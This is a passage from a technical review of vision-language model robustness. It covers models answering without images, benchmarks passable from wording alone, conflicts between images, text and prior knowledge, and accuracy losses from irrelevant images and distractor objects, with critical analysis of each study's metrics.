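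The evidence can be absent even when the model is given an image. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026), which also tests unrelated, blank and noisy images, reports mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models on 19,004 samples. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) adds a harder case, in which the image is genuine and of the right kind but is not the one the question is about. Mirage rates across its ten base models ranged from 45% to 88%. Further training eliminated mirages on blank images but not all of those on wrong images of the right kind, so testing only blank images would miss the errors that remain. Some of these cases may be impossible to detect, since a question such as "Is the heart enlarged?" fits any chest X-ray.

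### Benchmarks that a model can pass without looking

If models answer confidently without an image, their scores on image benchmarks may owe less to the images than they seem to. Asadi and colleagues measure this with a mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{A_{\text{no image}}}{A_{\text{image}}}$$

Four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on the same questions, on average across six benchmarks, when the images or video frames were missing. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top.

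The score doesn't correct for lucky guesses. MicroVQA has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of them correctly without the images and 61.5% with them, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 71%. Each question has five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. Subtracting 20 points from both accuracies lowers the score to 57%. Guessing has a larger effect on yes-or-no questions, which make up the entire radiology set in this study.

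Asadi and colleagues also write that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Their own figures for Gemini-3-Pro on MicroVQA do not fit this. The model answered 32.1% of questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points, more than half of the 68.8%.

A text-only model gives clearer evidence that some benchmark questions can be answered without the image. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays with the X-rays removed, beat every frontier model in the comparison on held-out questions from the same benchmark. It also beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on this benchmark can therefore come from the wording alone. The result doesn't show that the other models ignore X-rays, because the text-only model had the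 advantage of training on questions from the same source.

Benchmark designers often look for such leaks by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This check probably misses some. On three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess than when it received the same questions with no mention of the missing image. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that acts as if it has an image draws on cues it does not use when guessing. A simpler possibility is that the extra instruction, which also asked for a written reason, changed how the model answered.

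Asadi and colleagues' cleaning method, B-Clean, drops every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. For MicroVQA, this left 240 of the 1,042 questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions, so luck could explain a good part of the 77% removed. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is worse than guessing. This score doesn't show that GPT-5.1 made no use of the images, because B-Clean keeps only questions that all three models got wrong without them, which favours questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend the cleaned scores only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

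### Two possible kinds of mirage

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) proposes that two processes produce mirages. In the first, called textual bias, the model answers from the wording and does not use visual information. In the second, it forms an internal representation of visual content that is not there (a "spurious image") and answers from that. If this is right, removing telltale wording from training and test questions would reduce only the mirages caused by textual bias.

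They looked for signs of mirages in the models' activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer. To judge whether a model had used the image, they compared its replies to the same question with and without the image. They labelled the reply given with the image as mirage-like if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and as not mirage-like if the model declined to answer without the image. They also reworded each question four times and looked for questions where one wording produced a mirage-like reply and another did not.

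A simple classifier, or probe, then used the activations to predict which of the two labels applied. On radiology questions, it was right 75% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the replies reached 62% and 59%, so the activations contain information about mirages that the words do not. Another probe reached 97% and 96% by using the difference between the activations with and without the image. This result is less impressive because the labels also came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image.

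The evidence for two separate kinds is thinner. The probes generally did better on the radiology questions than on two sets of exam questions, which Ben-Levi and colleagues explain by supposing that the exam sets mix both kinds. They support this with a measure of how much the text of a question Q helps a model towards the correct answer a*, compared with an empty prompt Q₀ such as "What is the answer?":

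$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_0)$$

For Ovis2.5-2B, this averaged 1.20 and 0.30 on the exam sets but −0.41 on the radiology set, where the wording made the correct answer less likely. However, when Ben-Levi and colleagues divided the exam questions by whether a person would need the image, the probes did not improve, though they might have been expected to if this division matched the two kinds. The researchers call the distinction between the two kinds a hypothesis.

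### Opposite instructions about the same image

To test whether an instruction controls how a model uses an image, the tester has to show images that contradict prior knowledge rather than remove the image. The answer then shows whether the model relied on the image or on prior knowledge. Li and colleagues built a test of this kind, WhatIfVis, with 3,049 counterfactual images, which are images that contradict ordinary facts.

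One image shows the Eiffel Tower in a desert. The question "What is the Eiffel Tower surrounded by?" has two acceptable answers, "desert" from the image and "cityscape" from prior knowledge. The model answers twice, and only the instruction changes, from "Consider only the image to answer the question" to "Ignore the image to answer the question". The researchers then repeat both runs with a sentence that states the same odd fact in place of the image, and with "statement" in place of "image" in the instructions.

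The other questions concern colour (a watermelon with a red rind), number (an animal with an extra leg), relative size, and relative weight as shown on a balance. Two people checked each image and kept it only if the question made sense both with and without the image. The six models are two sizes from each of three families: Qwen2.5-VL (3 and 7 billion parameters), Qwen3.5 (4 and 9 billion), and Google's Gemma 4 (the E2B and E4B versions).

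A model earns credit for an item only if it obeys both instructions. Let eᵢ be the answer that the evidence supports on item i, and kᵢ the answer from prior knowledge. The main scoring method compares the probabilities that the model gives to these two answers, so an unusual choice of words does not count against it. Over N items, paired accuracy is

$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[p(e_i \mid \text{consider}) > p(k_i \mid \text{consider})\big] \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[p(k_i \mid \text{ignore}) > p(e_i \mid \text{ignore})\big]$$

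The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A model that always follows the image scores 100% on "consider" and 0% on "ignore", so its paired accuracy is 0%. Choosing each answer by coin toss would give 25%.

The six models averaged 14.7% when the evidence was an image and 43.4% when it was a sentence. When told to consider the evidence, they preferred its answer 45.7% of the time for images and 73.9% for sentences. When told to ignore it, they preferred the answer from prior knowledge 68.9% of the time for images and 69.5% for sentences.

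All these averages use the same scoring method, so they can also be used to calculate how often the instruction made no difference. If a is the share of items on which the model obeys "consider", b the share on which it obeys "ignore", and P the share on which it obeys both, then a − P is the share on which it follows the evidence under both instructions, and b − P is the share on which it follows prior knowledge under both. The instruction therefore makes no difference on a + b − 2P of the items.

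| Answer the model prefers | Images | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| The one the instruction asks for, both times | 14.7% | 43.4% |
| The evidence's answer, both times | 31.0% | 30.5% |
| The prior-knowledge answer, both times | 54.2% | 26.1% |
| The opposite of what the instruction asks for, both times | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Changing "consider" to "ignore" left the preferred answer the same on about 85% of items with images and 57% with sentences, averaged with equal weight for each of the five kinds of question. When the preferred answer did change, it almost always changed in the way the instruction called for.

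Li and colleagues conclude that the models struggle almost entirely with following images and hardly at all with ignoring them, since the "ignore" scores are nearly equal for images and sentences. This is less certain because, with images, 54.2 of the 68.9 "ignore" points come from items on which the model preferred the prior-knowledge answer whatever the instruction. The model has to change its answer to ignore the evidence only on items where it follows the evidence when told to. On those items, the models ignored the evidence when told to in about 32% of cases with images (14.7 out of 45.7) and 59% with sentences (43.4 out of 73.9). However, the image items and the sentence items in this comparison may be of different sorts. If models follow an image mainly when their prior knowledge is weak, they will also find it harder to return to that knowledge.

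The comparison favours text because a sentence states the odd fact outright, whereas a model shown an animal with five legs has to count the legs. Li and colleagues therefore describe the sentence scores as an upper bound, not a fair match for the images. On questions about number, the models averaged 2.8% with images and 60.4% with sentences, but on colour, which needs no counting or inference, they averaged 32.8% and 49.1%. The 16-point gap on colour is probably a better estimate of how much the image itself lowers scores than the overall gap of 29 points.

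In all three families, the gap was wider in the larger model, growing from 9.1 to 20.6 points in Qwen2.5-VL, from 18.0 to 55.8 in Qwen3.5 and from 26.8 to 41.5 in Gemma 4. The gap can widen because text scores improve faster than image scores, so it doesn't show that larger models handle images worse. With only two sizes per family, none of them large, the trend is a poor guide to frontier models. The models also had to answer without working through the problem first, which probably hurt them most on number and weight. Fine-tuning and steering raised the image scores considerably, so the low scores are not a fixed limit.

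### Not seeing or not using

A model that says a five-legged horse has four legs may have failed to encode the fifth leg, or may have encoded it but answered from prior knowledge. To distinguish these cases, Li and colleagues tried to reconstruct the image from the model's internal representation of it.

They took the final-layer visual tokens from three of the smaller models and fed them through a small connecting network into an image generator. They trained the generator and the connecting network only on ordinary photographs, so neither had learned to draw animals with extra legs. Any extra leg in a redrawn picture must therefore have come from information in the visual tokens. Two people then identified the animal, its colour and its number of legs in each redrawn picture.

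The unusual number of legs survived in 93.4% of the pictures from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 97.8% of those from Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E2B, although all three models had scored close to zero on questions about the same images. In smaller samples of 50 images each for colour, size and weight, the redrawn pictures preserved the unusual feature 92% to 98% of the time. Fine texture came out blurred, so the result covers only coarse features such as shape, colour and number, and a tester can't assume that details like the small print on a shop poster survive equally well.

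This is good evidence that the encoder preserved the fifth leg, but weaker evidence that prior knowledge overrode it, because a generator can copy five legs without counting them, while the model has to count them. Li and colleagues classify any failure that occurs after the image information has arrived as a failure to use it, including an inability to count.

*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses questions to check whether a model recognizes what an image shows before testing whether its answer follows the image. In one photograph, women are playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. The model first answers questions about whether the photograph shows soccer and whether the women are playing it, then about false pairings such as women playing volleyball. After that, it has to complete the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach",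 for which the text alone suggests "volleyball". The researchers ran this test on five open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters.

When the models passed all these checks, they usually completed the caption correctly too. They were right in 90% to 96% of cases where the text very strongly favoured a wrong word, and in 93% to 98% where it did so less strongly. All five models were less accurate when the text favoured the wrong word very strongly, by 1.8 to 7.8 points, but these differences are based on few errors. The largest drop, in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, comes from about one error in 43 cases where the text favoured the wrong word less strongly and ten in 99 where it did so very strongly.

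The models had the most trouble at an earlier step, rejecting false pairings. When four of the models kept a wrong word suggested by the text, they had rejected the false pairings in only 16% to 30% of cases, compared with 53% to 61% when they used the image to correct the word. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that misleading visual cues are central to the problem. But the right answer was "no" for the false pairings and "yes" for all the questions before them, so a model that tends to agree would show the same pattern.

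The two studies' results are compatible if the strength of the conflict between the image and prior knowledge affects which one a model follows. Soccer on a beach is only slightly less expected than volleyball, and models shown it usually reported it. A five-legged horse conflicts with nearly everything a model has learned about how many legs horses have.

### When words contradict the image

A user may also supply text that disagrees with the image, such as an outdated caption or a web page with false information in its code. Here the model has to choose between two parts of its input. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten models from around 2024 by adding a false description to each image and warning the model that the text might be wrong. To see which source won, they used only questions to which the model gave one answer from the image alone and another from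 the text alone:

$$\text{text preference} = \frac{\text{answers that match the text}}{\text{answers that match the text or the image}}$$

| Model | Everyday photos | Documents | Maths diagrams | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6% | 3.2% | 29.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 27.1% | 18.0% | 49.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2% | 37.4% | 70.2% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5% | 87.8% | 84.2% | 59.2% |

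Deng and colleagues call this "blind faith in text", a label that fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B better than Claude Sonnet. Most of the models followed the false text more often on maths diagrams than on photographs, perhaps because they were less confident about what the diagrams showed; the researchers found that models tend to follow whichever source gives them the more confident answer. The ratio can understate the harm because it leaves out answers that match neither source. Qwen2-VL-7B usually followed the image on everyday photographs, but the false text still cut its accuracy from 85.5% to 50.8%.

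Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, found no such fixed preference in 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. To establish what each model would answer from prior knowledge, they asked it each factual question five times without evidence and kept the question only if all five answers agreed. Then they gave the model a passage that contradicted this answer, either as typed text or as an image of the same text.

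Several models followed the passage more often when it was shown as an image than when it was typed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about two and a half times as often on one set of questions and about 1.6 times as often on another. The difference was smaller for GPT-5.4 and slight for most open models, while the two LLaVA models followed typed text more often. Because these images contain only printed words, the result is weak evidence about photographs.

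Lee and colleagues gave models a typed passage and an image of a different passage, each supporting a different wrong answer. The order of the two often determined which one a model followed. Reversing it switched the overall preference of 8 of the 13 models on one set of questions and 6 on the other. Most of those models favoured whichever source came second. Deng and colleagues had found the opposite in Phi-3.5, which relied on the text more when it came first. A tester therefore has to try both orders on each model.

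These reversals also weaken one explanation for the preference for text. Deng and colleagues derive a bound on a model's expected error, which for tasks with images contains the term

$$\frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$$

where N is the amount of text-only training data, M the amount of data with images, and ε_cross the error that comes from learning both together. For text-only tasks, the fraction is M/(N+M). With Zyphra's training data, the fractions would be roughly 99% and 1%. But a bound limits how large an error can be and does not say how large it is. And an imbalance in training data stays the same when the user swaps the order of the inputs, so it can't explain why the preference changes.

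Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, put both sources of information in the image, for example by printing "skateboard" across a picture of a tennis racket, and told the model which one to report. Across 47 models, accuracy on the simpler tasks averaged 85.2% when the two sources agreed and 56.7% when they conflicted. On pictures with printed labels, the models read the word correctly 82.0% of the time and named the object correctly 72.1% of the time. When the two sources were a word and the colour of its letters, most models were about equally accurate at reporting either one.

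Larger models handled the simpler conflicts much better than smaller ones, and some did almost as well as when the sources agreed. This is consistent with the widening gap in WhatIfVis, which can grow even while image scores improve. On Wang and colleagues' harder tasks, which combine two conflicts, larger models still fell below chance when the sources disagreed. Few of the study's questions set the image against prior knowledge as WhatIfVis does.

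Findings are more consistent on the effect of instructions than on which source models follow. In Deng and colleagues' test, changing "Please focus on the text" to "Please focus on the image" lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's average text preference only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Lee and colleagues asked models to consider text and image jointly, which moved Qwen2.5-VL-7B closer to an even balance. With the image placed first, GPT-5.4 followed the two sources about equally often before this request, but followed the image about six times as often as the text after it.

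## Testing for attention to irrelevant image content

Users rarely tell a model which parts of its input to ignore, and three kinds of irrelevant image content each need their own test. The first is an irrelevant image attached to a text task, such as a street photograph left over from an earlier question when the user asks for the sum of three prices. The second is a set of irrelevant images alongside the relevant one, as when a user asks about a bicycle in one photograph and attaches five more from the same walk. The third is irrelevant objects within a single image, such as a sale poster and a van in the photograph of the bicycle. In each test, the added content must leave the correct answer unchanged, because otherwise a changed answer is not a mistake.

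### An irrelevant image added to a text task

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, use the term "modality interference" for errors caused by a kind of input the task does not need. They gave 15 open models multiple-choice text questions from MMLU and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. They paired each question with random pixels, a plain black or white image, or an unrelated real photograph.

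Compared with random pixels, the photographs lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points on OpenBookQA and 1.5 points on MMLU. On OpenBookQA, InternVL2-2B lost the most (10.1 points) and LLaVA-Next-110B the least (0.3). Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the newest models in the group, lost 1.3 points.

LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 63.8% on OpenBookQA with a photograph, 65.9% with random pixels and 69.1% with a white image. The photograph therefore lowered the score by 2.1 points compared with random pixels, or 5.3 points compared with a white image. None of these runs leaves the image out, so the scores don't measure any harm done by the random pixels themselves. A tester should include a run with no image.

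The kind of image also matters. When Cai and colleagues attached screenshots of phone apps instead of photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 85.9% to 69.3% on OpenBookQA and from 69.3% to 57.0% on MMLU. Photographs had lowered the same model's OpenBookQA score by 5.3 points in one set of results and 8.4 in another. Screenshots may have a larger effect because they are full of words and buttons, which look more like part of a question than a landscape does.

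The reverse test adds irrelevant text to an image task. The models had to name the object in a photograph after reading either unrelated scientific facts or a description that falsely linked the photograph to one of the wrong options. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs of animals and everyday objects, the unrelated facts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on average and the false descriptions by 26.1. The false descriptions lowered InstructBLIP-7B's accuracy from 92.0% to 13.6%, but Qwen3-VL-8B's only from 99.3% to 97.2%.

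A false description supports a wrong answer, so it belongs with the false captions that Deng and colleagues used to contradict images, not with distractors. Among irrelevant inputs, unrelated text harmed image tasks about as little as unrelated photographs harmed text tasks. This comparison is rough because naming an object is easy for most of these models. Cai and colleagues also did not test long conversations, in which far more unrelated text would come before the image.

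### Rating words with a picture attached

An attached image can also shift a judgment without making it plainly wrong. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, asked models to rate about 2,100 English words for concreteness, on a scale from 1 to 5, and for imagery, meaning how easily a word brings a picture to mind, on a scale from 1 to 7. People had already rated the same words. The error is the typical distance between the model's rating r̂ and the human rating r:

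$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{r}_i - r_i)^2}$$

Five vision-language models rated each word with no image, a white image, random noise, a photograph retrieved for that word, or a photograph retrieved for a different word. Three text-only models rated the words alone. One of them, Qwen2.5, is the text-only counterpart of Qwen2.5-VL, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The table gives both models' errors, with photographs from ImageNet.

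| Words | Qwen2.5, text only | Qwen2.5-VL, no image | Qwen2.5-VL, white image | Qwen2.5-VL, photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Concrete | 0.77 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 0.82 |
| Hard to picture | 1.39 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 2.34 |
| Easy to picture | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

Photographs made Qwen2.5-VL less accurate on abstract words and words that are hard to picture, and more accurate on the others. Across all words, its error on concreteness hardly changed, but its error on imagery rose from 1.39 to 1.78. The text-only model, Qwen2.5, had an imagery error of 1.28, so the photographs caused most of the difference between it and Qwen2.5-VL with photographs.

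The photographs pushed ratings upward, which explains the pattern. Human ratings for abstract words are low, so the increase moves the model's ratings further from them, while for concrete words it often brings the two closer. People gave the word "nature" an average concreteness of 2.92. Qwen2.5-VL rated it 3 with a white image or noise and 5 with a photograph. Photographs retrieved for a different word also disrupted the ratings, but not consistently in one direction.

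Results varied among the other models. Pixtral's error on abstract words fell from 1.56 with no image to 1.30 with a photograph and 0.70 with a white image. For every vision-language model, either no image or a white image gave a smaller error on abstract and hard-to-picture words than matching photographs from either source, although the difference on abstract words was tiny for LLaVA 1.5.

A photograph retrieved for a word may be relevant to how easily that word brings a picture to mind, so the models may have had reason to use it. To test this, Jiang and colleagues asked 50 people to rate 500 of the words with a white image or a photograph. The photographs raised people's ratings too, but without the same broad loss of accuracy. This makes it unlikely that the models' errors are just a reasonable reading of an ambiguous request, although the human study covered only imagery and the photographs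 for abstract words were often poor matches. A one-sentence warning that the image might be irrelevant removed some of the models' errors.

### Irrelevant images beside the relevant one

A model given several images has to find the relevant one and then use it to answer. Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, separated these two steps for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. They added one, two, three or five distractor images to 9,052 multiple-choice questions that each need only one image. The questions come from five benchmarks: CLEVR (sizes of computer-drawn shapes), What's Up (where one object is relative to another), MIMIC (counting), and CV-Bench and BLINK (mixtures of counting, position, depth and similar skills).

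The distractors had to be irrelevant without being obviously out of place, so Huynh and colleagues took them from the same or similar collections, resized them to match the relevant image, and shuffled the order. For three of the benchmarks, they used a model to check whether each candidate image could support an answer by itself, and rejected any that could. For CLEVR, they checked this exactly, using the data from which the scenes were generated. MIMIC came with its own distractors. Many CV-Bench questions ask about an object marked with a coloured box, so they drew boxes of the same colours on the distractors. They also removed phrases such as "in the image" from every question, so that the wording stayed the same regardless of the number of images.

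Models sometimes favour an option because of its position in the list. To control for this, the researchers asked each question once for every rotation of its options, so that the correct answer appeared in each position once. If aᵢ is the share of rotations in which the model answers question i correctly, then for N questions,

$$\text{mean accuracy} = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_N}{N}, \qquad \text{circular accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of questions with } a_i = 1}{N}$$

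Mean accuracy gives partial credit, while circular accuracy counts a question only if the model gets it right in every rotation of the answer options. Suppose a model answers four questions with four options each. Without distractors, it gets three questions right in all four rotations and the fourth wrong in all four, so both measures are 75%. With distractors, it gets every question right in three of the four rotations. Mean accuracy is still 12/16, or 75%, but circular accuracy falls to zero. Random guessing would average 25% on mean accuracy and 1 in 256 on circular accuracy.

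Averaged over the three models and five benchmarks, mean accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one distractor and 13.3 with five. With five distractors, circular accuracy fell by about 19 points in each model, from 70.7% to 51.4% in Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy fell most on questions about position. On What's Up, Qwen2.5-VL's circular accuracy fell from 92.2% to 52.7%.

Extra images also lengthen the input, which might cause errors whatever the images show. When Huynh and colleagues replaced the distractors with black images of the same size, mean accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with one image and 3.2 with five. About three quarters of the loss with five distractors therefore came from their content. This share varies widely between benchmarks. On MIMIC, Qwen2.5-VL lost 5.2 points with real distractors and 4.0 with black images, so most of the harm to counting may come from length alone.

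### When the model knows which image matters

Answering from the wrong image is a large part of the problem for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. When asked which of six images a question was about, it chose correctly only 26% to 34% of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with 17% expected from guessing. It strongly tended to choose the second image. InternVL3-8B was right 52% to 84% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 82% to 99%. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mean accuracy dropped by 20 points even on CLEVR, where it almost always identified the right image.

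A model that can identify the relevant image when asked may not do so when it answers directly, so Huynh and colleagues also told the models which image to use. Five distractors had lowered Qwen2.5-VL's mean accuracy by 13.1 points, and telling it which image to use recovered 2.3 of those points. Letting the model choose the image first and then reminding it of its choice recovered 1.4 points. Counting only the cases in which it chose correctly, this method recovered about a quarter of the loss.

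These averages hide two opposite results.

| Benchmark | Relevant image alone | Five distractors | Five distractors, relevant image named |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 87.7% | 67.7% | 79.3% |
| What's Up | 97.1% | 74.1% | 85.5% |
| CV-Bench | 78.3% | 66.9% | 63.4% |
| MIMIC | 74.6% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| BLINK | 64.8% | 58.8% | 54.5% |
| Average | 80.5% | 67.4% | 69.7% |

Naming the image recovered 58% of the loss on CLEVR and about half on What's Up, but it lowered accuracy on the other three benchmarks, and average circular accuracy fell from 51.4% to 45.6%. Telling a model where to look seems unlikely to reduce its accuracy, and a difference in answer format may explain the drop. The prompt that named the image also required exactly one letter, with no punctuation or explanation, while the ordinary prompt had a looser instruction to answer with the letter. There was no run of the stricter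 prompt with a single image, so we can't tell how much of the drop it caused.

The averages may therefore understate how much naming the image helps. But even where it helped most, 8 to 12 points of the loss remained. Choosing the wrong image is not the main problem for Qwen2.5-VL, and the distractors still interfere after the relevant image has been identified. Accuracy returned to its original level when the model was given only the image it had correctly chosen, but this adds little evidence because that input is the same as in the single-image test.

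### The route from distractor to answer

Information from a distractor could reach the answer by mixing into the visual tokens of the relevant image, by mixing into the question's tokens, or by passing directly to the position from which the model produces its answer. Huynh and colleagues tested these routes in Qwen2.5-VL by cutting some of the attention links and checking whether the answers improved.

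To cut a link, the researchers added a mask M to the match scores in the attention formula:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

M is minus infinity for each link being cut and zero for every other link. Cutting a link means the receiving token gets no information from the token at the other end, and the model's weights stay the same.

They applied the mask to two groups of questions. The model answered the 2,323 "broken" questions correctly in every rotation without distractors, but not with five distractors. It answered the other 4,118 correctly in both conditions, so they show whether a cut itself reduces accuracy. These are the results of cutting links in layers 9 to 17 of the model's 28.

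| Links cut | Broken questions repaired | Correct answers damaged |
|---|---|---|
| From distractors to everything else | 56% | 5% |
| From distractors to the text after the images | 47% | 5% |
| From all earlier input to each image | 10% | 57% |
| From distractors to the answer position only | 3% | 2% |

Cutting the links from distractors to text corrected the answers to nearly as many questions as cutting the distractors off completely, and mostly the same ones. Cutting only their direct links to the answer position corrected almost none. This suggests that the question's tokens absorb content from the distractors and the answer position then takes it from the question. The attention weights are consistent with this. The answer position gave more than 90% of its attention to text, and its attention to the question peaked around layer 14. The question's tokens gave 10–15% of their attention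 to images, and the relevant image's share of that fell from 57–66% with one distractor to 23–39% with five.

The comparison between 47% and 10% is imperfect because the cut between images blocks more than it needs to. Huynh and colleagues copied this cut from an earlier method for training models on several images, and it also stops the relevant image's tokens from using the system prompt at the start of the input. This may be why it damaged more than half of the correct answers. A cut that separated only the distractors from the relevant image might have repaired more. The results also depend on which layers are cut. In layers 0 to 8, the cut between images repaired 29% of the broken questions, and the cut from distractors to text repaired 19%.

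Separating the images from one another still leaves an important route open, through the distractors' links to text. Cutting those links in all 28 layers repaired 57% of the broken questions. A user can't apply this remedy without knowing beforehand which images are distractors, but training the model to give the same answer with and without them also had some success.

### Distracting objects inside one image

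In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) built Idis, a test of how models handle distractors that appear in the same image as the relevant content. The test has more than 277,000 examples. They ran it on four open reasoning models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, Intern-S1-mini and R1-OneVision-7B.

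One part of Idis starts from 4,050 photographs, each showing one main object from one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or vehicle. An image generator added one to four objects to each photograph, and reviewers checked that the original object was still there and uncovered. The added objects fit the right category (a bowl beside a dog), suggest another category (a birdcage beside a dog) or suggest none (an umbrella). The model must name the main object's category.

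Accuracy fell as the number of distractors rose. Objects that suggested another category reduced it most, while those that fit the right category reduced it little or not at all. Larger distractors also reduced accuracy more than small ones. In a separate set, Bae and colleagues pasted in cut-out objects at three sizes. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 96.1% with small distractors to 94.0% with large ones, and R1-OneVision-7B's fell from 92.9% to 88.3%.

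Some of these errors are debatable. In one picture, an insect sits on a flower among a toy bone, a dog bed, a food bowl and a tennis ball. The question asks for the category that best describes the main object. The expected answer is "insect", but the model chose "dog" because most of the objects had to do with dogs. A person might hesitate too, and Bae and colleagues do not report how often people gave the expected answer. The unedited photographs also had a much lower resolution than the edited ones, so it is safer to compare pictures with one distractor to pictures with four than to compare either with the originals.

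The other part of Idis avoids the first problem. It uses mathematics questions about a particular diagram and adds figures in a blank strip to the right. A question about the angles of a triangle doesn't become ambiguous when a circle appears beside it. Accuracy fell here too, mostly with the first distractor.

To see how the distractors led to errors, the researchers counted the visual features that each model mentioned in its written reasoning and calculated

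$$r = \frac{\text{features of distractors}}{\text{all features mentioned}}$$

On the photographs with misleading objects, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking answered correctly more than 97% of the time when r was below 20% and almost never when r was above 50%. This correlation alone doesn't show that the written features cause the error, because a model that had already chosen the wrong object would naturally write about it. To test for causation, Bae and colleagues blocked the final answer's attention to parts of the reasoning. Accuracy rose when they blocked attention to the distractor features and fell when they blocked attention to the correct object's features, which suggests that the answer depends on what the model has written.

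### Why irrelevant words lengthen the reasoning

Bae and colleagues studied reasoning models partly because Gema and colleagues had found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) that irrelevant text makes text-only models reason for longer and answer less accurately. Bae and colleagues tested whether irrelevant objects in an image have the same effect, and compared them with irrelevant sentences in the prompt. They used the same vision-language models for both tests, so any difference between the results can't come from a different backbone.

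Irrelevant sentences had much the same effect as in the text-only models. When a mathematics question contained four such sentences instead of one, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's reasoning averaged 3,181 words instead of 2,558, and accuracy fell. Irrelevant objects in photographs also lowered accuracy, but the reasoning became slightly shorter, from 397 tokens with one object to 361 with four. Handwritten formulas beside a diagram had the same effect as other visual distractors, so the effect appears to depend on whether the content is in an image or in the prompt, rather than on whether it consists of words.

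This may be because a sentence in the prompt gives the model more to discuss. On the mathematics questions, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking mentioned irrelevant sentences in 95% of its responses when the prompt contained one and 97% when it contained four, and the average number of mentions rose from 49 to 106. But it mentioned irrelevant figures in about a quarter of its responses, however many figures there were. The model's sentences about the distractors accounted for 89% of the extra length by a generous count and 41% by a stricter one.

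This does not explain how a figure that the model never mentions can lower its accuracy. One possible explanation is the route that Huynh and colleagues traced, by which content from an image can enter the question's tokens without appearing in the written reasoning. They traced it in a different model that answered without reasoning first, so this explanation is tentative. But Bae and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements would miss this kind of influence.

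The rule that visual distractors don't lengthen reasoning also has exceptions. Waterbirds, an older test, places birds against land or water, and the background can suggest the wrong kind of bird. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 93.6% when the background matched the bird and 76.4% when it did not, and its reasoning was 31% longer on the mismatched images. GLM-4.1V's reasoning was 46% longer on those images. The two groups contain different pictures, so the background may not be the only cause. Still, a tester can't rely on response length to identify the kind of distractor that affected a response.

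### Reasoning models, blur and meaningful distractors

*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model to reason helps it recognize what is irrelevant, by comparing reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from. The test, Distract-Bench, has 506 images from three collections of mathematics and exam questions. Each image has an addition that is true and plausible but irrelevant to the question. People designed 100 examples, GPT-5.5 used these as patterns to write instructions for an image generator, and reviewers checked every result.

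| Model | Original image | With distractor | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 73.7% | 92.1% |
| MMR1 (reasoning) | 83.4% | 75.3% | 90.3% |
| OpenVLThinker (reasoning) | 82.2% | 69.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8% | 83.6% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (reasoning) | 85.0% | 81.0% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o | 76.7% | 69.2% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 95.6% |

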